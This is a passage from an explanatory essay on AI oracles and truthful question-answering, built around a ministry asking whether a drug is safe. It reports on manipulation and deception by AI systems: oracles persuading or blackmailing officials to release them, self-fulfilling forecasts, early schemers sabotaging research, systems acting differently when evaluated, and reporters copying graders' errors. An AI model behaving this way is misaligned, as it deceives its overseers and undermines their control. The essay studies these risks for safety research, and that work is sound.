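He gives a clearer version in *Safe AI from question-answering*. It assumes a box that answers yes-or-no questions and is never predictably worse at them than some particular human. In the hardest case for the proposal, the box understands only mathematics and gives the probability that a statement is true. An AI with two options then asks the box which one its user would think best after considering the situation at great length. Christiano turns this into mathematics in three steps:

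1. **Define the user.** The user becomes a function from inputs (what they see and hear) to outputs (what they say and do). Recorded examples and a rule for learning from them pick out the function. The rule can be far too slow for anyone to carry out, because it only has to define something.
2. **Define "at great length".** The imaginary user enters a simple virtual environment and can stay there as long as they like. They might become smarter, develop new sciences or simulate a whole civilisation before deciding.
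3. **Define the decision.** The user gives the outcome of each option a utility from 0 to 1, then chooses at random in such a way that the two probabilities differ by as much as the two utilities. If licensing the drug leads to 0.7 and banning it leads to 0.5, the user chooses to license it with probability 0.6.

The box estimates the result of this process without anyone ever running it, much as a mathematician can have a hunch about whether an unproved conjecture is true.

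The random choice in the third step lets Christiano prove that if another AI, B, would achieve a higher utility than this one, A, then B must also be better at answering some set of these questions. The proof follows B's decisions and tracks the utility that would result if A took over after each one. Suppose A alone would achieve 0.5, B's first decision raises this to 0.6, and its second raises it to 0.7. Because of how the third step works, each rise of 0.1 means that B's choice was 10 percentage points more likely than A's to match the user's choice. So nobody can get better results from a different design without a better way of answering questions.

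This guarantee is weaker than it sounds if the AI makes many decisions. If its chance of answering each question correctly is lower by one in a million, the loss over a million decisions can equal the whole difference between the best possible outcome and the worst.

The definitions could also go wrong. Many functions fit any finite record of what a person has said and done. A natural rule is to choose the simplest program that reproduces the record, but *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that this program might simulate another universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, instead of modeling the person. The inhabitants could reproduce the record perfectly and then change the user's decision to suit themselves. The post also discusses objections, for example that the inhabitants would need a great deal of computing power, and that groups with different aims might cancel out each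 other's influence. This scenario is very speculative. A more ordinary worry is that a record of someone's working life is weak evidence of what they would do after a thousand years alone in a virtual environment.

Christiano himself raises a similar worry, that the imaginary user might conclude they are in a simulation and start behaving erratically. Nobody can run the process, so there is no way to test the definition or train the AI on correct examples.

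Thinking for a long time may not even lead to good answers. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a person who spends a few days on a question and can consult an oracle that gives their own considered judgement on any other question. He concedes that a four-year-old with this oracle would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy, but hopes that adults are different because they know to ask how they should approach a question. He also considers an answer that spreads like a virus by leading anyone who consults it to give the same answer to the next question. The best answer the officials reach about the drug may be to run another trial, however long they reflect.

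Christiano is troubled by the problems with his proposal but thinks it is more likely to succeed than to fail dangerously. If it failed, he would expect it simply not to work. Nobody can check this for the ministry's case without running the process. The officials might also see no reason to obey versions of themselves they would no longer recognise.

### Rewriting the drug question

The ministry would probably do better to make the value judgement itself and ask for a forecast. Decision analysts test whether a forecast question is clear enough by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every measurable fact about the past and future but never exercises judgement. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what the question means, it isn't clear enough.

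| Version of the question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the drug safe? | Who takes it, how much, for how long, and what counts as harm |
| 2. Will the drug kill anyone? | The number of deaths. The answer is "yes" for almost any drug that enough people take |
| 3. If a billion adults take the drug, how many of them will die? | The dose and the period. Everyone dies eventually, so the literal answer is a billion |
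| 4. If they take 20 mg a day for twenty years, how many will die in that time? | How many would have died anyway |
| 5. How many more will die than if they took the current standard drug? | Illness, and harm to anyone else |
| 6. How many more deaths and serious illnesses will there be, among the takers and everyone else, and how likely is each range of numbers? | Harm after year twenty, and what people will do in practice |

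The fourth version is nearly useless, though it looks precise. If 1 per cent of these adults would die each year without the drug, about 182 million of the billion would die within twenty years. A drug that killed another 10,000 would raise the total by less than one part in 10,000, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such forecast.

The comparison in the fifth version matters just as much. If the standard drug would kill 50,000 of the same people, a new drug that kills 10,000 saves 40,000 lives. Compared with taking nothing, the new drug might cause 10,000 deaths, or save millions of lives if the disease is deadly.

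The clairvoyant can't answer the fifth version, because no record will ever show what would have happened to the same people on the other drug. The ministry can fix the question by describing an experiment that randomly divides a billion adults between the two drugs, and asking for the difference in death rates. Nobody has to run the experiment, but the question is now about something people could count.

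The sixth version still assumes that everyone takes 20 mg a day. In practice some people will forget, take double doses, or mix the drug with alcohol. The ministry's decision depends on what will happen if it licenses the drug, which depends on the warnings it issues and how closely it monitors patients. If it wants the forecast before it settles either of those, it would have to ask for a separate forecast for each plan.

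Adding detail to a question can also make the answer omit something important. A question about 20 mg gives the system no reason to mention that 40 mg is lethal, even if many doctors would prescribe 40 mg.

### True answers that mislead

Suppose the ministry asks whether anyone in the trial died of liver failure, and the system answers "no". That could be true because two patients with failing livers left the trial a week before they died. The system answered the question as worded, but the officials wanted to know whether the drug causes liver failure.

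Questions can also assume something false. "What is the highest safe dose in pregnancy?" assumes some dose is safe. A system that must reply with a number might give the least harmful dose, which the ministry would then print on the packet. It would be better to ask first whether any dose is safe, and to let the system reject a question's premise.

Rules about how the system should work can also be read literally. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, an online discussion, one participant suggested telling the oracle to use no more than 100 kWh of energy in total to answer. Others replied that it is hard to define what counts as using energy, and that 100 kWh might be enough to build something else that would finish the work and return the answer.

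A system that wanted to help would avoid most of these traps by considering why the ministry was asking. The ministry would therefore need very careful wording only if the system was poor at guessing what people want, or did not care. If it did not care, careful wording might not be enough, because the system would be better than the ministry at finding loopholes.

### How current models handle wording and ambiguity

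Current models are much better than Christiano's box at guessing what people want, but their answers still depend on the wording. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a small Gemini model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. It then reworded the instructions in three ways, keeping the definitions and thresholds the same, and tested each version on 1,000 tasks. The new labels agreed with the original ones for 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3 per cent of tasks. Rewording therefore came with as many as 157 changed labels, though some of these may have been borderline cases or ordinary variation between runs.

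Other studies also suggest that phrasing affects a model's answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the number of different answers models gave to a test question rose with the number of paraphrases. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra spaces or polite phrases changed some predictions. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews evidence that paraphrasing a political statement can switch a model from agreeing to disagreeing. Larger models are generally less sensitive to such changes, but not immune. A superintelligence might hardly be affected by stray spaces, but it could still give different answers to two questions that the ministry wrongly thought were the same.

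No known style of wording solves the problem. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 versions of the instructions given to models that grade other models' work, looking at six features of wording. None of the six consistently made different models agree more. The ministry might ask a question in several ways to expose a mismatch in meaning, and this could also expose an answer that depends on the wording.

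The system could also ask the ministry to clarify its question. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, so machines should be uncertain about what people want, and that this uncertainty would make machines more deferential. An AI that wasn't sure which patients the ministry had in mind would have a reason to ask.

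Models rarely ask for clarification unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80 per cent of the time. When given only the question, they typically answered it more than 95 per cent of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

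Su and Cardie suggest that training teaches models to hide their doubts by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful. The ministry could get around this by asking the system to list the possible meanings of its question before asking for an answer. However, the models attributed ambiguity to missing scope, such as an unspecified region or level of detail, less often than people did, and missing scope is much of what is wrong with "Is the drug safe?".

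The models in this study were fairly old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may ask for clarification more often. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) also found that people rarely ask directly about ambiguous wording, while models sometimes do. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested models with simulated users who could be vague, contradictory or factually wrong. Most models scored above 70 per cent overall, but their accuracy fell sharply on the second turn and further on the third, and they increasingly failed to ask for clarification when they should have.

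### Not knowing what to ask

Clarification helps only if the ministry has raised the right subject. In the late 1950s, doctors prescribed the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The usual questions about sedatives were about the people who took them, not their unborn children, so wording those questions better would not have helped.

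Users could ask the system what to ask, but the answer may not help them. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one participant proposed asking which question he should ask, given his own values. Another replied that the oracle might name that same question as the one to ask. If he asked for the answer to the question he ought to ask, it might say "42", which would be no use unless he knew the question.

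The officials would do better to ask for the ten facts most likely to change the ministry's decision and the evidence for each. They could then investigate a fact they would never have thought of, such as "the drug damages the eggs of unborn girls". But to choose the ten, the system would need to know what the ministry cares about and aim to help. Choosing them would also give it the kind of influence that worried Bob when Alice proposed letting the AI suggest theorems. A system that aimed to get the drug on the market could list ten true but minor facts, and the officials would spend their time on those.

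## Oracle designs and the motive to answer truthfully

A system that wanted the drug on the market could mislead the ministry however well the officials phrased their questions. People who propose oracles hope to build a system that wants nothing of the kind. Their proposals generally assume that:

1. The system can affect the world only through its answers.
2. Its only aim is to answer questions.
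3. It can't serve that aim by changing the world or the person who asks.

A system could satisfy some of these conditions without the others. A prisoner who can only pass notes through a slot in the door satisfies the first, even if he uses every note to try to get out. A forecaster who cares only about being right satisfies the second, but she may not satisfy the third, because she could start a fire to make her prediction of one come true.

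Many current chatbots have trouble with the third condition. Developers often train them by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues point out that this rewards an answer for its effect on the rater, so a chatbot may do better by flattering the rater than by informing them.

*Thinking inside the box* examined methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain that some danger would remain even if engineers could seal the system off perfectly, because the officials would read its answers and act on them. The oracle could use those answers to persuade, bribe or blackmail the officials, or give advice whose side effects eventually led to its release. They also mention informal experiments in which a person playing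 the oracle, with only human abilities, tried to talk another person into letting it out and succeeded surprisingly often.

### Whether an oracle needs goals

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky challenged the second assumption. He was responding to people who thought that an AI that just answered questions would need no goals, and he argued that it would need them to decide how to think. To answer the drug question, a superintelligence would have to choose which parts of biology to model in detail, which records to examine more closely and when to stop. Then it would have to pick one reply from an enormous number of possible ones.

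People overlook this because answering a simple question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything. But you did want to answer, and you could only because you had bought a watch and learned as a baby to turn your head and look at things.

Yudkowsky worries that a process powerful enough to find superintelligent answers might also find unwelcome ways of achieving its goal. For example, an AI whose goal was to answer as many questions as possible might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions.

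Forbidding the AI to affect the world except through its answers doesn't solve the problem. A spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on things outside the room, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. If every effect carries an infinite penalty, then every option is infinitely bad, and the AI can't use the rule to choose between them. The designers would have to specify which effects count, and Yudkowsky thinks this requires much of the same work as building an AI that shares human values. He claims only that building an oracle doesn't avoid the hard problem, not that it is impossible.

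Some readers of the post replied that an oracle would have limited power, which they saw as either a safeguard or a drawback. One pointed out that an AI that only gives advice can do less than one that acts, and that keeping people involved would slow it down, so its owners might lose out to somebody who had built an army of robots. Another expected the first oracles to be forecasters that predict their next observations from past ones, and noted that it is not easy to ask such a machine how to take over the world.

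A better reply is that a goal about how to think need not be a goal about the world. A chess program searches through millions of positions for a good move, but its search covers only moves, so it doesn't consider bribing the arbiter. Yudkowsky's argument shows that an oracle must select among thoughts, but not that it must also select among futures. Whether it does depends on how its builders define and train its aim. "Be as accurate as possible about the drug" could give it a reason to acquire more computers, whereas "find the best explanation of this fixed set of records" gives it less reason to do so.

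### A forecast that makes itself true

An oracle that can only answer questions may still gain by changing the world, if its answer affects what it is predicting. Suppose the ministry asks how likely pharmacies are to run out of insulin this winter. If nobody reads the forecast, the probability is 0.2. If the ministry publishes a forecast of x, worried patients stock up, and the probability becomes 0.2 + 0.7x.

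Only one published forecast would turn out to be accurate. Setting x = 0.2 + 0.7x gives x = 2/3.

Suppose the oracle's trainers penalise it by the square of its error, so that it loses (1 − x)² if there is a shortage and x² if there isn't. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that when a forecast can't affect the outcome, the forecaster expects to do best by reporting its real belief. Here, however, the forecast does affect the outcome, and the expected loss works out as

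0.2 + 0.3x − 0.4x².

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a shortage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 34% | 0.24 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The oracle scores best by announcing that a shortage is certain, which makes one very likely. It needs no ill will towards patients to do this. Its record would also look good, because a shortage would follow nine out of ten such forecasts. The officials could not tell that shortages would have occurred in only two out of ten of these cases if the oracle had said nothing.

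If the forecast has less influence, the oracle might instead understate the danger. If publishing a forecast of x makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.3x, the best-scoring forecast is 12.5 per cent, but publishing it makes the true probability almost 24 per cent.

According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Armstrong and O'Rourke were the first to raise this concern about oracles, and Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for it in 2020. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could solve the problem. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out, so the honest forecast of the insulin shortage is two-thirds.

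They prove that any strictly proper scoring rule will sometimes reward a dishonest forecast more than the honest one, even when only one honest forecast is possible. Under fairly mild assumptions, and leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. They also generated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for each. On average, these forecasts were 0.10 away from the probabilities that resulted from making them, about the same distance as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

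For a question with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But such a rule must penalize a mistake near one probability vastly more than the same mistake near another. An AI trained this way might forecast well when the probability is near two-thirds and badly when it is near one-half. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this.

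Changing the training works better than changing the score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome's probabilities fixed while the oracle improves its forecast, then updating them and repeating, so that the oracle never gains by moving the outcome. If it first forecasts 20 per cent, the probability becomes 34 per cent, so it forecasts 34 per cent next. The next two forecasts are 44 and 51 per cent, and later ones keep rising towards two-thirds.

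The forecast it ends up with is honest, but publishing it still makes a shortage more than three times as likely. There may also be several honest forecasts, some much worse for people than others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all be accurate once published. With repeated updating, an oracle that started below 60 per cent would end up at 10, and one that started above 60 would end up at 90. The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so an oracle scored this way has no reason to prefer the lower one.

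The ministry would face a related problem if it used forecasts to choose between treatments. Suppose a new treatment cures half of patients and an old one cures a tenth. The ministry asks how likely each is to cure the next patient and uses the one with the higher forecast. If the oracle answers honestly, the patient gets the new treatment and the oracle's expected loss is 0.25. If it falsely gives the new treatment a 5 per cent chance, the patient gets the old one and the oracle's expected loss falls to 0.09. The ministry doesn't find out that the 5 per cent was false, because the new treatment is never tried.

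*Joint Scoring Rules* cites a 2011 result by Chen and colleagues that a decision maker can get accurate forecasts by giving every option some chance of being chosen. The ministry would then have to give some patients a treatment it believed to be worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes having several predictors compete for a fixed total reward, which is one way of comparing oracles.

### Rewarding only answers that nobody reads

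Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove any reward for influencing people. It would answer the insulin question as follows:

1. The oracle writes down its forecast, which a machine stores before anyone can see it.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the forecast. It might do this one time in 100.
3. If the device spares the forecast, the machine gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. The officials then read the forecast.
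4. If the device erases the forecast, nobody ever reads it. An automatic checker keeps a copy, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the forecast, F is what happens, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the forecast is erased and 0 otherwise. An answer that persuades officials to release the oracle earns nothing, because whenever officials read an answer, its reward is already fixed at zero. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast. For insulin, it would say 20 per cent.

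If the ministry publishes that figure, the probability rises to 34 per cent and the forecast is wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the predictions, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero only for the predictions nobody saw.

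For many decisions, this is the forecast the ministry needs. To decide whether to order more insulin, it should ask what will happen if nobody responds to the forecast. It could then keep the answer confidential to avoid panic.

Making the oracle safe in this way would have several drawbacks for the ministry. It would lose about one answer in 100 and could not ask another oracle the same question. If it did, the first oracle could predict that people would read the second one's forecast, so its own forecast would describe a world influenced by a published forecast. The network also learns only from erased answers. If it needed 1,000 of them, the ministry would have to ask about 100,000 questions, though it could reduce that number by erasing every answer during an initial training period.

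The checker must also be able to observe the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is erased. To get a properly rewarded forecast about the drug, the ministry would have to be prepared to give people the drug for twenty years without seeing the forecast. A more practical question would be how many participants in a planned trial will have liver damage after two years. The automatic system could check that, but the ministry would still have to infer the long-term risk itself.

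The design could also fail if the oracle found out whether its answer would be erased. An oracle that knew people would read its answer would expect a reward of zero whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to be accurate. The random device must therefore be unpredictable even to a superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior. An oracle might also manipulate the automatic checker, though this would be harder if the oracle could write only a number.

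All of this assumes that the oracle wants the reward its designers specified. Training may instead produce a system that gives excellent forecasts for some other reason, and Friedl and colleagues prove limits on how far training can secure honest answers.

### Limiting the oracle to a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list that people wrote in advance. A simple version can say only "yes" or "no", which gives one bit of information. A choice from a list of 1,024 (2¹⁰) answers gives 10 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones. Ten bits is barely more than one typed character, so it is hard to see how an oracle could use them to persuade someone to release it.

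The limit disappears if people keep asking questions. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry as much information as 125 typed characters, enough for a sentence or two. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the oracle to care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that were harmless individually but dangerous together.

Using several oracles doesn't automatically solve this. Suppose the officials believe a five-bit answer is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle has a reason to get its own half right. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a harmful message, expecting it to free them both.

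The ministry could use a low-bandwidth oracle to choose which of 1,024 compounds to test next. Testing all of them to check its choice would be expensive. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a cheaper method for a similar question about which research project to fund. The ministry would test the oracle's choice along with a compound picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. A bad choice would waste one trial. The officials could even judge the difference by their own impression.

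Insulin shortages are a bad subject for this design because people read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. In the example above, "no" would be right 80 per cent of the time and "yes" 90 per cent of the time, so the oracle would say "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

They also assume that people can draw up a list of safe answers, meaning answers that could not lead to the oracle's escape. Such answers can still do great harm in other ways. If the ministry asks whether to license the drug, a false "yes" is only a single bit, but it could expose a billion people to a poison. The officials can't remove the wrong answer from the list because they don't know which one it is. A short list makes persuasion harder, but the oracle can still choose the wrong answer from it.

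### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues (2026) set out a design for the Scientist AI, a predictor intended never to develop goals about the world. They contrast this with earlier work on containing a superintelligence that already has goals.

The design relies on separating claims from facts, as described earlier. If a manufacturer writes that its drug is safe, "the drug is safe" is one hypothesis that might help explain the statement, and "the manufacturer profits from saying so" is another. In training, the predictor has to estimate how likely such hypotheses are, so it should learn to identify what best explains the evidence instead of imitating what a manufacturer would say.

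The developers also have to train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after someone uses its forecasts. They can't compare several saved versions and keep the one whose published forecasts turned out most accurate, because that might favour a version that made its forecasts come true. They may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

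The predictor can still predict the effects of its own answers. For insulin, it could report a 20 per cent chance of a shortage if nobody publishes a forecast, and a chance of 0.2 + 0.7x if the ministry publishes a forecast of x. A separate program would decide what to release, following rules that people can inspect. If several forecasts would be accurate once published, those rules would determine which one to release, and the predictor would have no reason to prefer any of them.

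The separate program can also withhold an answer. Before releasing one, it queries the predictor for the probability of certain harms with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. Suppose a shortage counts as a harm. Publishing the self-consistent forecast raises the probability of a shortage from 20 per cent to 67 per cent. The odds rise eightfold, from 1:4 to 2:1, which is an increase of about 2.1 in log-odds. If the limit allowed the odds to no more than double, the program would withhold the forecast.

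An obvious weakness is that the predictor judges the risks of its own answers. If it wrongly believed that a dangerous answer was harmless, the check would let the answer through. Bengio and colleagues have a theorem about how likely training is to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm in spite of this check:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some predictors over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the theorem's upper limit on that chance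 would be 100%, which rules nothing out.

Bengio and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that both numbers are small. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or to make very large errors. A random predictor is unlikely to do either. They expect C to be modest because the training signal doesn't depend on consequences, and so doesn't point towards dangerous predictors. However, training might favour them by accident. For example, a predictor might need to be good at planning to predict people who plan, and might then start making plans of its own. They haven't ruled this out, and treat it as a risk to limit.

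Even if both numbers are small, the theorem doesn't rule out every kind of harm. It measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data, which may differ from what actually happens. It doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as calling the drug safe because the trial records contain no hint of later harm. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger systems that use the predictor to act, and it considers only one predictor at a time.

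The developers would still need a method for sorting claims from facts, and evidence that the predictor can tell them apart in subjects where the data contain mostly claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that it can, and leave the assumption for experiments to test. Their accuracy results describe a predictor whose data and computing power grow without limit. A real predictor would have to compensate for its errors by leaving a margin for them and abstaining when very uncertain.

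### Paying for disclosure

Designs like these try to prevent a system from having goals that compete with answering truthfully. Other proposals allow that it may have such goals anyway, and offer it something in return for admitting it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) is one of the most developed. An early schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers but has at most about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. The developers would ask it to demonstrate how it could deceive them, stop sabotaging their research, or reveal security flaws it had found. In return, they would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI can't enforce a contract itself.

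An early schemer might accept because its alternatives are poor. Its developers will soon replace it with a more capable system, which may have different goals and no reason to reward it. Being honest with people might be its best chance of getting anything it wants.

How much the developers would need to offer depends on how risk-averse the AI is. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that a misaligned but risk-averse AI might cooperate for a small payment. Suppose an AI can attempt a takeover that would give it all of the world's resources if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share it would accept instead, first if it values resources in proportion to their amount and then in proportion to the square root of that amount.

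| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Smallest offer, proportional | Smallest offer, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

In the last row, even the risk-averse AI wants nearly everything, so a superintelligence that expected to win would have little reason to make a deal. The ministry would do better to make a deal with a weaker, earlier system. That system might have helped build the superintelligence and might know whether anyone had tampered with the superintelligence's training.

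The table also assumes that the AI is sure of being paid. If it thought there was only a 10 per cent chance, the two offers in the first row would rise to 10 per cent and 1 per cent. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that AIs would have good reason to be suspicious, because people control what AIs see and remember and routinely test them with made-up scenarios. It proposes that companies adopt a policy on when to be honest with AIs, which would include never deceiving them about deals. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops the idea. An AI could still wonder whether the policy itself was part of a test.

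*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* accepts that credibility is a problem but argues that people have given too little attention to other barriers. A company can't promise a share of humanity's future, for example, because it has no authority to give it away. AI might also advance so fast that deals would go from unnecessary to hopeless with hardly any time in between. None of these barriers rules out every deal, and a generous offer can partly make up for doubts about payment.

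Developers don't need to settle whether an AI has feelings or beliefs before offering it a deal. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, said in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI only has to act as if it can make deals. Developers do need to check what the AI gives them in return, since an AI with nothing to confess might accept an offer anyway. The taxonomy describes deals as most promising when they seek evidence of misalignment that people can verify at once. If the system told the ministry where it had hidden a flaw in its analysis of the trial, statisticians could check that afternoon.

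Paying the AI to answer truthfully about whether the drug is safe would be much harder. Redwood Research suggests holding most of a payment in trust until people can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal. For the drug, that could take twenty years. If the payment depended on how many people had died, an AI that had called the drug safe would gain by keeping the recorded deaths low, and it might find it easier to change the records than to prevent the deaths.

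## Finding out whether the answer is what the system believes

A system can give false answers without wanting anything from the ministry. To teach a system to answer questions, developers usually grade its answers and reward the good ones. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the graders would accept. As long as the graders are right, both habits produce the same answers, so nobody can tell from the answers which one it has learned.

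### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI controls the vault's machinery in order to protect a diamond. The owner can see the diamond through a camera but can't follow most of what the machinery does. The AI decides what to do as follows:

1. It considers many possible sequences of actions.
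2. For each one, a part called the predictor works out what the camera would show.
3. The AI estimates how good that video would look to a person.
4. It carries out the sequence with the best-looking video.

Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. But the predictor must have the information needed to tell them apart, because once the camera no longer shows the real room, the predictor can only predict the video correctly by taking the tampering into account.

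The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. They would rather ask the AI, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The question is about the room, so nobody has to settle what the AI wants or whether it is lying. The ministry is in a similar position, except that it sees trial records instead of a video and wants to know about the patients.

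To get answers, the developers would add a second part, the reporter, which can draw on everything the predictor has worked out. They would train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened, for example because a much weaker AI was running the vault and its attempts at tampering were obvious. They would then hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases. This seems plausible at first, since the predictor already has the information and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that information into words.

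However, two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports that it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.
- **The evaluation simulator**, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, considers only the actions and the video. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and says that.

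If a thief leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. Grading errors favour the simulator, because when a grader marks a true answer wrong, the translator loses a mark, while the simulator predicts the error and does not.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. They treated the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely, so the breaker's success doesn't show that a real reporter would be dishonest. They considered richer training data and ways of favouring the translator, and argued that none of these was enough. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why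 the problem is hard.

### What grading can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues contribute to that understanding. They represent their weather reporter's situation as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no record of sunshine to grade against. A second diagram shows the world as the system believes it to be.

Their theorems are mostly about "robustly capable" systems, which give the answers that earn the most reward however conditions change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", but the reward depends on the actual wind. A robustly capable reporter that learned of the fault would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

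A football referee can honestly make a wrong call because his linesmen were mistaken, or because he wrongly believes they took bribes and overrules them when they are right. He lacks information in the first case and has a false picture of the world in the second. The first theorem, described earlier, covers systems with neither problem, whose honest answers are exactly the true ones.

This suggests that developers could get honesty by rewarding truth. But they can only reward what their graders believe to be true, and the second theorem concerns graders who make mistakes. Suppose they mark 1,000 answers about whether past drugs were safe, and make 50 mistakes. A system that knows the truth in every case could earn the following marks:

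| The graders' mistakes | Marks for honest answers | Marks for an evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 950 | 950 |
| Calling a drug safe whenever the sick patients left the trial early | 950 | 1,000 |

Nobody can predict a random slip, so the simulator's best guess is still that the graders will judge correctly. But the mistakes in the second row follow a pattern that a system can learn. Friedl and colleagues prove that if graders make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.

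This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a system that gets full marks must give false answers wherever those earn marks. A real system might score slightly below perfect and stay honest, but further training would push it towards copying the mistakes.

The third theorem shows that asking only questions whose answers the developers are certain of doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and never makes a mistake during training. A system could learn to recognise correct programs, or it could learn to predict the engineer's label. Both systems would give the same answers until someone showed them a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator if the grader would be wrong about anything outside the training questions and the training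 doesn't favour any one system among those that do equally well on them.

The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest system, but it doesn't give the probability of getting one. It would still hold if the training produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000. It also assumes that the training is indifferent between systems that score equally well. Real training methods probably favour some of these systems, perhaps those that are simpler to learn, but it isn't clear that the favoured ones would be honest.

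Developers could also use information from inside the system as feedback, as Friedl and colleagues suggest, because the result covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that both sides use the same variables and the same names for them, so a guarantee is impossible even without an ontology mismatch.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but this works only if the auctioneer hands over the object each time. Similarly, a scoring rule needs an outcome to score the answer against. The developers want a system that keeps answering honestly after training, when nobody will reward it for its answer about year fifteen.

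### Rewarding confessions

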